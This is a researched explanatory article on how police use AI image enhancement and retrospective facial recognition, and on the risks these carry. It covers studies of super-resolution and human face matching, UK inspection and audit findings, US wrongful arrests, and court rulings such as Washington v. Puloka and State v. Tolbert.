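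PULSE, which Duke University researchers published in 2020, made the problem famous. It searched artificial faces for one that matched the original picture when shrunk, and could turn a face 16 pixels wide into one 1,024 pixels wide. From a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. Newer software produces more convincing faces, but the footage still provides no more information about the person's appearance.

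### Why number plates are easier

A number plate has a known typeface and only a few dozen possible characters, so a smudged character may match only one or two of them. That is why sharpening helped so much in the test by Nascimento and colleagues. The two networks that did best with a single distant image were built for plates and allowed 29.9 per cent of plates to be read perfectly, compared with 18 to 20 per cent for general-purpose sharpening software.

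Recorded detail mattered more than the choice of software. With five frames and the same sharpening, the software read 61 per cent of plates from the higher-resolution video but 24 per cent from the lower-resolution video. Accuracy scores on artificially degraded pictures can be far too high. One network, LPSRGAN, had scored 93.9 per cent on such a set but scored 19.6 per cent in this test.

The winners of the 2026 competition trained their sharpening and reading software together, but Laroca and colleagues found that the common feature of the strongest entries was good use of all five frames, which contain information the camera actually recorded.

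Police may not always know that software has sharpened a plate. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) gives an example of super-resolution changing the letters GQB to 608. It warns that if a camera made such a change itself, the picture could become evidence against the person whose plate matches the altered characters. The paper proposes a way to recover the unsharpened picture, which would be important if the camera had saved no other version.

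### Does restoration help software match faces?

A restored face might still help a search, even if it proves nothing by itself. *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on BRIAR, the collection of long-range video described earlier, in which moving air blurs and warps the picture. The test had 424 people to find and 675 others in the gallery. One network removed the blur and warping, and AdaFace then matched the faces.

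The researchers compared four approaches: leaving the videos alone, restoring all of them, restoring only those that a third network predicted would benefit, and training the restoration and matching to work together.

| Measure | Left alone | All restored | Some restored | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs accepted, with 0.1% of different pairs wrongly accepted | 62.6% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
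| Right person in the top 20 | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| People in the gallery missed, at an FPIR of 1% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Restoring every video improved the first measure and worsened the other two. Joint training did best, but its gains over using unrestored videos were only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The paper describes the last column in one place as joint training alone and in another as joint training added to selective restoration, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

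Restoration had little room to improve matching for most videos. In a separate set of 1,689, the right person already ranked first in 63.5 per cent and stayed there after restoration. Restoration helped more consistently on a selection of videos with strong long-range turbulence, where it raised the share with the right person in the top 20 from 45.3 to 46.7 per cent. But it sometimes made matching worse on very poor videos. The network had learned what faces usually look like, including their symmetry and the positions of their features, and could smooth away details that distinguished one person from another.

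A picture's appearance was a poor guide to how well it matched. In one example, restoration made a face visibly clearer but lowered its similarity score. The researchers also trained the restoration network for recognition alone, without penalising poor-looking pictures. On test images with simulated turbulence, the squared error of its pictures rose about 40-fold, but the share of same-person pairs it accepted barely changed, from 63.5 to 63.6 per cent. The share of people it missed rose only from 51.6 to 52.5 per cent.

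Training the matching software on poor footage helped far more than cleaning up the footage. In another experiment, such training raised the share of searches with the right person in the top 20 from 65.1 to 73.9 per cent, while restoration alone raised it to 67.2 per cent. A police force would probably do better to buy software trained on footage like its own. But ordinary CCTV suffers more from low resolution and compression than from turbulence, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

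### Washington v. Puloka

The leading American ruling on AI-enhanced video concerns footage that the defence wanted to use. The defendant, Puloka, faced trial over a triple killing at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence claimed that the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation and then shooting in self-defence.

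The defence's expert, a film-maker named Racherbaeumer, processed the video with Topaz Video AI and then with an Adobe program. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules Against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence*, he did this because the original had low resolution, motion blur and blocky edges, and he said the software had "intelligently" enlarged it and made objects sharper and smoother. Resch reports that Racherbaeumer said under cross-examination that he did not know what videos the developers had trained the software on or whether it used generative AI.

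The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, who said the new version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the software had both added and removed information. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that he called the result a fake video that made forensic analysis impossible. Topaz Labs said it strongly recommended against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

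In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts apply the Frye test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. The judge decided that those experts were forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that they had neither reviewed nor accepted the method and could not reproduce its results. He also found that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and that the risk of confusing the jury and turning the case into a trial about software outweighed any value it had. The jury saw the original and convicted Puloka, who was sentenced to life without parole.

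The important objection to the video is that the values of the new pixels came partly from other people's videos, by a process that nobody in court could explain or repeat, with no known error rate. The pixel count is the weakest part of the case against the video, because traditional enlargement by four in each direction also creates 15 new pixels for every recorded one.

As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published American decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence, and no appeal court had reversed the Puloka ruling. But a report by the University of Colorado Boulder says lawyers increasingly submit AI-enhanced recordings, which some trial judges allow and others do not. It adds that not every defendant can afford the technology.

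Bontke (2026), in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*, reports that an Arizona appeals court upheld a man's manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the victim. Nobody had offered the video as a clearer version of a recording, so the ruling does not settle how courts should treat enhanced CCTV.

### How a sharpened picture misled the public

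On 10 September 2025, someone shot the activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university. The next day, the FBI published grainy pictures of a man in a cap and sunglasses, and the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted what it called a "much clearer image" on Facebook. PolitiFact reports that the picture had a watermark from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

In the AI-generated picture, the man's face had smooth, waxy skin, he wore a watch that was not in the original, and the flag on his shirt was distorted. People shared the post more than 1,000 times, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The office later added a warning but refused to delete the post. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes how, after police published a photograph of the man they had arrested, people compared it with the AI picture, found differences in the ears and mouth,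 and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man.

Such pictures can also lead people to wrongly identify someone who was not involved. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Grok generated an unmasked picture of a masked immigration agent who had shot a woman in Minneapolis. The mask hid much of his face, so the software had to invent the hidden part. Tuquero's *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (2026) found that people had attached the name of a Missouri gun shop owner, who was not the agent, to the picture.

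The software's changes are easier to see when the real object is available for comparison. In September 2026, Auckland police posted a photograph of a recovered Fender bass guitar worth $4,299. A staff member had used AI because the original photograph was blurry, and the software put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on the instrument. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) says this broke the force's AI policy.

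### When enhancement is useful, and how to make it checkable

There is a good case for enhancement that stays close to the recording. Brightening or steadying a video can help an officer notice a bag or a second man, and the officer can then look for them in the original. Publishing the enhanced video can also bring in witnesses. During the search for the Brown University gunman in December 2025, police released what they called "enhanced" video of a masked person of interest, according to CBS News' *Brown University shooting investigators release new "enhanced" footage of person of interest*. Columbia Gorge News reports that a police official in the same case urged people not to rely on AI-generated pictures. Police did not say how they had enhanced their video, but releasing it was consistent with that warning if they had used only the recording.

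A lead does not need to meet the standard of proof in a trial, so generated detail may be acceptable where police can easily check it. Sharpening a number plate can produce several possible numbers, and officers can rule most of them out by the vehicle's make and colour. A reconstructed face is a much riskier lead. If detectives search the custody photographs with it, strangers who share its invented features may rank higher on the candidate list, and the operator will then compare those strangers with the same invented features.

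Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who spoke to FOX 13 News, disagrees with people who compare these faces to police sketches. A sketch contains something a witness remembers and looks like a drawing, while a reconstructed face looks like a photograph but adds no information about the suspect. Bueermann also pointed out that someone who recognises the real suspect may not call the police if a widely shared AI picture doesn't look like him.

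Good records would let another examiner check what the software did. The table draws largely on what Resch advises defence lawyers to demand.

| Record | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|
| Original file in its native format | Compare the two versions and try traditional methods |
| Software, version, settings and any random starting number | Repeat the process exactly |
| All versions produced, and the reason for choosing one | See whether other attempts produced a different face |
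| Information about the training pictures | Look for groups of people or conditions they left out |
| Test results on similar footage | Estimate how often the software gets details wrong |

Signs such as waxy skin or a tattoo that changes shape between frames can reveal AI processing, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Repeating the process and getting the same result doesn't show that the result is accurate, since software can produce the same wrong face every time. To test the software used in the robbery case, police could film volunteers at night on the camera opposite the shop, run the footage through the same software and compare the results with the volunteers' real faces.

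## Human checking and wrongful arrests

Suppose a search with the robber's face returns 20 custody photographs. If the operator thinks one of them could be the same man, they pass the match to the investigating officer, as POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains. That officer reviews the pictures again and should follow up all reasonable enquiries, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023).

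The government relies heavily on human checks. After tests showed that the police software returned more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others, the Home Office's *Summary* said police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from this bias.

The operator's task is hard because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different from the robber. The operator could reject most of 20 random men at a glance, but these 20 are the ones the software rated most like the robber.

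Even a careful operator can produce many wrong leads. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person they are looking for is in the database in 100 of them. The software lists the right person in all 100, and the operator picks that person out in half. In the other 900 searches, the operator confirms a stranger 5 per cent of the time and correctly rejects every candidate in the rest. Police then have 50 correct leads and 45 wrong ones. These figures are invented, but real operators may well do worse.

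### How well people match strangers' faces

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that checks passport applications for fraud. The software searched a large database of passport photographs and returned a list of the eight most similar faces. Participants had to decide whether any of them showed the applicant. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult applicants and more than 60 per cent of those for children.

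Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes. All three groups compared passport photographs, which are far clearer than most CCTV stills.

Experience alone seems to help little. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and long-serving officers were no more accurate than new recruits.

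People may overestimate this skill because they are so good at recognising friends. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues showed CCTV clips of university lecturers to students who knew them, students who did not, and experienced police officers. The participants then looked at clear photographs and judged which people they had seen. Students who knew the lecturers were very accurate despite the poor footage. The other students did badly, and the police officers did no better. The participants had to rely on memory, whereas an operator can compare both pictures on screen. But the operator has normally never met the robber, so cannot rely on familiarity with the face.

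Low resolution makes direct comparison harder too. *The Effect of Image Pixelation on Unfamiliar-Face Matching* (Bindemann, Attard and colleagues, 2013) reports that people matched clear photographs with pixelated ones steadily less accurately as the pixels got larger, and were close to guessing when a face was only 8 pixels wide. The robber's face is 19 pixels wide on the camera opposite the shop, and darkness, blur and compression reduce the detail further. Making the pixelated picture smaller on the screen improved accuracy in the study, so an operator who enlarges a poor still to fill the monitor may be making the comparison harder.

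Training can make people more careful with poor-quality images. For *The Effect of Image Quality and Forensic Expertise in Facial Image Comparisons* (2015), a study relevant to surveillance evidence, Norell, Läthén and colleagues asked forensic experts and untrained people to compare 30 pairs of facial images of varying quality. The experts made fewer false matches and missed fewer true ones. Unlike the untrained participants, they also drew more cautious conclusions when image quality was low.

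### Examiners, super-recognisers and teams

The best-known comparison of specialists is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* by Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018). Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, from certain that they showed the same person to certain that they showed different people. Professionals had three months and could use their normal tools, while students had 30 seconds per pair.

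The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone rates a random pair showing the same person higher than a random pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Who judged the pairs | Number of people | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
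| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best software tested, from 2017 | | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner combined with that software | | 1.00 |

Accuracy varied widely within every group, including super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces), so a job title is a poor guarantee of skill. When shown photographs of two different people, facial examiners were certain they were the same person about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for students. However, the test used photographs taken from the front, so it doesn't show how often an examiner would make this mistake with a dark CCTV still.

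The Metropolitan Police has recruited super-recognisers from its own ranks. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of four of them. All four performed well above normal levels on both good and degraded pictures. Four people are too few to show what a whole unit could do, but forces could test for this ability when they choose operators.

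Selecting operators for their skill at comparing faces may work better than giving them a short course. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested people before and after four courses. Courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93 per cent of trainees believed they had improved. The researchers found some evidence that a three-day course helped. The government's assurance that operators are trained therefore means little without the length of the course and the operators' test results.

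In the experiment that produced a perfect median score for an examiner and software together, the two rated the same pairs separately, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Averaging could correct errors because the examiner and the software tended to make different mistakes. In a police search, however, the operator sees only the faces the software selects, so the operator's errors are more likely to follow the software's.

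### How rankings and scores influence the operator

Research on fingerprints shows how a ranked list can mislead experienced people. For *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues changed the position of the matching print in lists from a fingerprint search system, and inserted 3,680 lists into the normal work of 23 examiners. How often examiners missed the match depended on its position, and their false identifications were more common near the top of the list. They sometimes chose a wrong print near the top even though the right one was further down.

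*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found a similar effect when 376 volunteers compared pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels did not change how well volunteers could tell matching and non-matching pairs apart, but they moved the ratings about one step towards the label. In a doubtful case, that can turn "not sure" into "probably him". Labels from humans had as much influence as labels from computers, even though the volunteers trusted computers more.

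A similarity score can mislead investigators because it looks like a probability. If the offender is not in the database, every candidate is the wrong person, even one whose photograph scores 93 per cent. An investigator who reads that score as a probability may conclude that there is only a 7 per cent chance of arresting the wrong person.

Police could reduce these effects by hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates before the operator sees them. A second operator could repeat the comparison without knowing the first one's answer. The second operator would need to see the whole list, because seeing only the chosen candidate would reveal that answer.

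### Why a witness may add little

An investigator may try to corroborate the match by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness in a line-up. The witness is likely to respond to the same resemblance that put the candidate on the software's list, so an identification may not be independent evidence.

Suppose a witness picks the robber out of a line-up 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the witness picks an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time if police found him through something other than his face, such as a number plate, and 50 per cent of the time if software chose him because he looks like the robber. The table applies these invented rates to 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects.

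| How police found the suspects | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number plate | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Face search | 70 | 50 | 58% |

When a witness identifies the candidate from a face search, the probability that police have the right person barely rises above the even chance they started with. The identification adds even less if the witness has only watched the same CCTV. More photographs of the candidate don't help much either, because they test the same resemblance to the person in the footage.

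Useful corroboration comes from evidence other than appearance. Phone records may place the candidate in another town, or police may find stolen goods at his home. His height, which face-matching software normally does not use, may also rule him out. After the Barrow burglary, Cumbria's officers had a stolen bank card and a torn fleece as evidence.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

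In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published the inspection of retrospective facial recognition that the Home Office requested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, reports failures at several stages of the check.

Some users uploaded unsuitable probe images, such as those that were blurred or showed several faces. An operator can reject the candidates such a search returns, but cannot compare features missing from the probe image.

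Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", or that they needed to make further enquiries before acting. Others did not always make enough enquiries to corroborate a match. The inspectors found that in a small number of cases, officers had relied so heavily on the results that they acted inappropriately.

These failures weaken the second check most. An operator who passes on a doubtful candidate may assume the investigator will look for other evidence, while the investigator may assume a trained specialist has already confirmed the identity. They may not realise that nobody has shown the man was near the shop.

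The inspectors wrote only of "some" and "a small number", which does not show how common the failures are. Missing records may partly explain why. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports that police did not always log their searches. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said this meant people could become suspects without realising why. Pete Fussey, a University of Southampton professor who used to advise police on facial recognition, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny. However, inspectors had found investigators who accepted the computer's suggestions without further checks.

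Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities.

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the same inspectorate had recently told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation. This could solve cases that police would otherwise abandon. But police often close an investigation because they have no other evidence, so a match found then is particularly hard to corroborate. The recommendation is sensible only if officers are willing to close the case when they cannot confirm the match.

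### What the data protection regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also audited police facial recognition. It published its expectations for forces in August 2026 after finding mixed results, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the audits covered five forces and that compliance was lower for retrospective searches than for live cameras.

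The difference is worrying because retrospective searches are much more widespread. Public attention may explain part of the difference, since a camera van on a high street attracts protesters and journalists, whereas an officer can upload a still from a desk without anyone outside the force noticing.

The ICO called for senior oversight of the technology and training for everyone who uses it. It also wanted forces to take images for retrospective searches from "appropriate sources" and to record where each image came from, how they used it and who received it. Such a record would help an investigator discover, for example, that a probe image was a screenshot of a sharpened copy. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports good practice and weaknesses in the audited forces, including Leicestershire Police, where the auditors looked at retrospective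 searches.

Scotland had a more basic gap. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland had no specific policy for retrospective image searches.

None of these reviews measured how often operators choose the wrong person. An audit can show that an operator attended a course and filled in a form, but an operator who did both could still confirm a wrong match.

### Four arrests in the United States

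The best-documented mistakes come from the United States, where lawsuits and journalists have uncovered how police went from a still to an arrest.

The first widely known wrongful arrest following a face recognition match was that of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. In October 2018, a thief took five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's camera recorded a heavily built man in a baseball cap, but the light was poor and his face was not clearly visible. Michigan State Police searched a database with a still from the footage, and an old driving licence photograph of Williams came ninth on the list of possible matches.

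Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She picked him, but she had seen the theft only on the footage. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. In the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, Hill (2020) describes how Williams held the CCTV picture beside his face to show the detectives that it was not him. They had not checked where he was during the theft, although a video he had posted online showed him driving home from work at about that time.

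Prosecutors dropped the case against Williams. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that followed directly from one. The line-up rule addresses the main weakness in the case against him, since the line-up had seemed to confirm the search.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, before they agreed to those rules. After a carjacking, a detective requested a facial recognition search using petrol station footage of the carjacker's companion, a woman, and the software returned a 2015 police photograph of Porcha Woodruff. The victim picked that photograph from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her, but nobody had described the woman in the footage as pregnant. The detective could have looked at a more recent picture of Woodruff or visited her before seeking a warrant.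 Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges a month later. The victim's identification was wrong, although it looked stronger than the one in Williams's case because the victim had met the companion in person.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, two months after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. Cramer and Hill (2025) reconstructed the case in the New York Times article *How the N.Y.P.D.'s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man in Jail*. Police ran a grainy CCTV still through facial recognition software, which returned six candidates, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. The woman picked Williams from a line-up.

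She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed about 160 pounds, but Williams was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. The search result came with a warning that it was not enough for an arrest, but the detectives treated the woman's choice as the additional evidence they needed. They did not obtain his phone records or check with his employer before arresting him. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

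In the fourth case, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in November 2023. According to Action News Jax (2025), software compared the restaurant's footage with photographs and returned a 93 per cent match with a man from Fort Myers, around 300 miles away. Witnesses then picked him from a line-up. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. The distance was a good reason to look for evidence of a journey before arresting him, although it does not prove that he was innocent.

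All four cases included a line-up as well as a face search, so police could say they had not relied on software alone, but each line-up tested the same resemblance that had produced the lead. Better software might have prevented some of these arrests, but checking the suspects' height or whereabouts could have prevented them regardless of the search results.

### How common are wrongful arrests?

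By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search. Its investigation, *Arrested by AI* (2025), also found that 15 police departments had arrested people identified by software without other evidence linking them to the crime. Basic checks, such as looking into alibis, would probably have cleared most of the eight before their arrests.

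CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that the New York Police Department ran about 26,000 searches and that there were gaps in oversight. Citing the inspectorate, it also reports that UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 per cent of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match.

It is tempting to divide the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches and conclude that mistakes are extremely rare. But the eight cases came from the whole country over several years, while the 26,000 searches were by one force. The useful figure would be:

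wrongful arrest rate = innocent people arrested after a face search / all people arrested after a face search

Nobody knows how many face searches have led to an arrest, or how many of the people arrested were innocent. The count of known wrongful arrests is too low because some innocent people never learn that police used a face search, others cannot afford a lawyer who might find out, and some may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. The total number of searches is far too high to use as the denominator for a wrongful arrest rate, because many searches return nobody useful and so cannot lead to an arrest.

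The 74 per cent figure does not measure accuracy either, since it depends on the threshold police set. In Scotland, only 1.5 per cent of searches of the same national database produced a match or lead. Differences between the forces are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Probably the UK figure counts what the software returned, and the Scottish figure counts what was left after an operator's check. If so, operators reject most of the candidates they see, which is reassuring, but the figures don't show how many of the accepted candidates were wrong.

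Searches also help police solve crimes that might otherwise go unsolved. The Home Office says they can identify a suspect in minutes instead of about 14 days, and *Police use of facial recognition* gives a burglary conviction as an example. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) says the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Faster identification can protect other victims and clear innocent suspects.

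These benefits are plausible, but police have measured neither them nor the mistakes well. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) describes how Cheshire Constabulary uses face searches to identify suspects in crimes such as theft, and lists the practice as "Untested". An estimate of the benefit would have to exclude suspects whom officers would have found without face searches.

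Police also make mistakes without software. The Innocence Project, an American legal charity, found that mistaken eyewitness identification had contributed to about 70 per cent of the convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. A fair assessment of face searches would compare them with the alternatives, such as circulating a still among officers to see whether anyone recognises the man. Software can compare his image with far more people than any officer knows, so it is more likely to find him, but also more likely to find a stranger who closely resembles him.

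Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. The wrongful arrests alone don't establish that, because most of them involved failures that police could correct. But they justify requiring officers to have evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance before making an arrest.

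Forces could measure their operators' errors fairly cheaply. They could film volunteers who are not in the database on ordinary CCTV, and mix the stills with real searches without telling the operators. If operators wrongly confirmed a match in 5 of 100 such searches, the estimated false match rate would be 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. A force would need several hundred searches to know whether its checking was improving.

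## Search results in court

Suppose a face search leads detectives to a man whose custody photograph resembles the convenience store robber, and they later find the stolen cash in his flat. At trial, the jury may hear about the cash but not the search. How police and prosecutors used the search determines whether anyone outside the police examines it.

| Use of the result | Legal test in the United States | Legal test in England and Wales | Who usually examines it |
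|---|---|---|---|
| Lead for further enquiries | No minimum level of suspicion | No minimum level of suspicion | Police |
| Ground for an arrest or search warrant | Probable cause | Reasonable grounds to suspect the person, or to believe the evidence is at the address | A judge or magistrate if police seek a warrant, normally without the defence present |
| Evidence of identity at trial | Reliable enough for the judge to admit; the whole case must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Much the same | Judge, defence and jury |

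### Why a lead can escape scrutiny

The rules on scientific evidence apply to what a party presents in court. If police use a match only to find a suspect, and prosecutors then rely on stolen cash found in the suspect's flat, nobody has to show that the software works. This is reasonable up to a point, since police can also act on an anonymous tip that would never be admissible. But it leaves a gap in scrutiny when the later evidence depends on the match, for example because officers needed the match to get a warrant to search the flat.

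The defence may not know that police used software. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes police reports that omit it and say only that officers identified a vehicle after reviewing footage and investigating further. A defence lawyer who reads such a report has no reason to ask about the software's error rates.

A match that police use to justify an arrest or a warrant should get more scrutiny, but it has to meet only a modest standard. In the Ohio appeals court opinion *State v. Tolbert*, Calabrese (2025) repeats the US Supreme Court's test for a search warrant, which is "a fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. American courts have declined to turn probable cause into a percentage. *Plausible Cause*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, argues that probable cause depends on explanation rather than statistics. Police must be able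 to explain why the facts point to wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine the explanation. On that view, a software match alone does not give an officer probable cause, however accurate the software is.

In Florida v. Harris (2013), the US Supreme Court accepted that a drug-detection dog's alert can justify searching a car if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests, even though the dog cannot explain its alert. Lawyers could make the same argument for face searches, but they would need tests on stills like the one in the case, and the published test of the British police software used sharp photographs.

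### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered a wrongful-arrest suit over an arrest allegedly based on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank, and that the match led police to Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested and jailed. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented.

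Osorio sued Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that Kilmer did not properly verify Osorio's identity, and that the department's policy allows face matches only as leads. Such policies are not unusual in the state, where a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) also states that a face search alone does not establish probable cause.

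Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the judge, S. Chad Meredith, to dismiss the case. He argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Without such a breach, qualified immunity protects American officials from many claims for damages. Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he had identified Osorio.

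The case is at an early stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone. The evidence may show that he did more, and he can claim immunity again once both sides have gathered it. The ruling does not settle how accurate the software was or how much corroboration would have been enough, and other federal trial judges do not have to follow it.

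How much corroboration police need could matter more than the rule against relying on a match alone. In 2025 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit. The judge found the arrest troubling but decided that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). The case involved a line-up identification as well as a face match. If a line-up counts as corroboration, police can comply with Meredith's rule by showing a witness the face that the software returned. In the invented example in the previous section, such a line-up raised the chance of having the right person only from 50 to 58 per cent.

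A judge can weigh a match properly only if the police also disclose what counts against it. In the Jacksonville Beach case, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's warrant application did not mention that the probe image was of low quality, or that a search of number plate records had indicated that the suspect's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the crime.

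### What police told the judge about Qeyeon Tolbert

In February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland, Ohio, recorded a man shooting another man, who later died. The picture was not clear enough to identify anyone, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Other cameras showed the gunman running back towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave that area and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional fusion centre, an office that shares intelligence between agencies. The centre ran them through Clearview AI's software, which searches photographs collected from the internet, and sent back Qeyeon Tolbert's name as a lead. He was on parole, and police believed he lived in the building.

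The software linked the man in the shop to Tolbert, but the detectives decided from his general appearance that the man in the shop was the gunman. Even a perfect face match would not have shown whether they were right about that.

In a sworn statement to the judge who issued the warrant, the detective said that police had "received an identification" through the fusion centre, but did not mention face recognition. The centre had warned in its report that the result was only a lead, that investigators must verify it independently, and that nobody could use it in a court filing. *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a brief for civil liberties and defence groups (Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson, 2026), quotes testimony that the search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people".

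Officers searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit like the gunman's. Tolbert's lawyers asked the trial court to exclude this evidence and to hold a hearing on whether face recognition was reliable. The court did not hold the hearing because prosecutors said they would not use the match at trial. In January 2025 the trial judge excluded the evidence from the apartment, comparing the fusion centre to an anonymous informant.

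The appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, but it did not approve the warrant. Calabrese and two other judges found that the trial judge had not answered the questions the law required, and sent the case back to him.

Under Franks v. Delaware, a 1978 Supreme Court case, the judge must decide whether the officer made a false statement in the warrant affidavit knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. If so, the judge removes the statement and asks whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause. An omission can count as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead the judge who issued the warrant or did not care whether it would.

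In Tolbert's case, that would mean removing the paragraph about the identification. The remaining paragraphs describe a gunman who ran towards the building and a similar man who went in and out of its front door six days later. Prosecutors can argue that this is enough, but the identification paragraph also contained the parole address, which pointed to Tolbert's apartment in particular. His lawyers say that video from the night of the shooting showed the man entering and leaving a different building.

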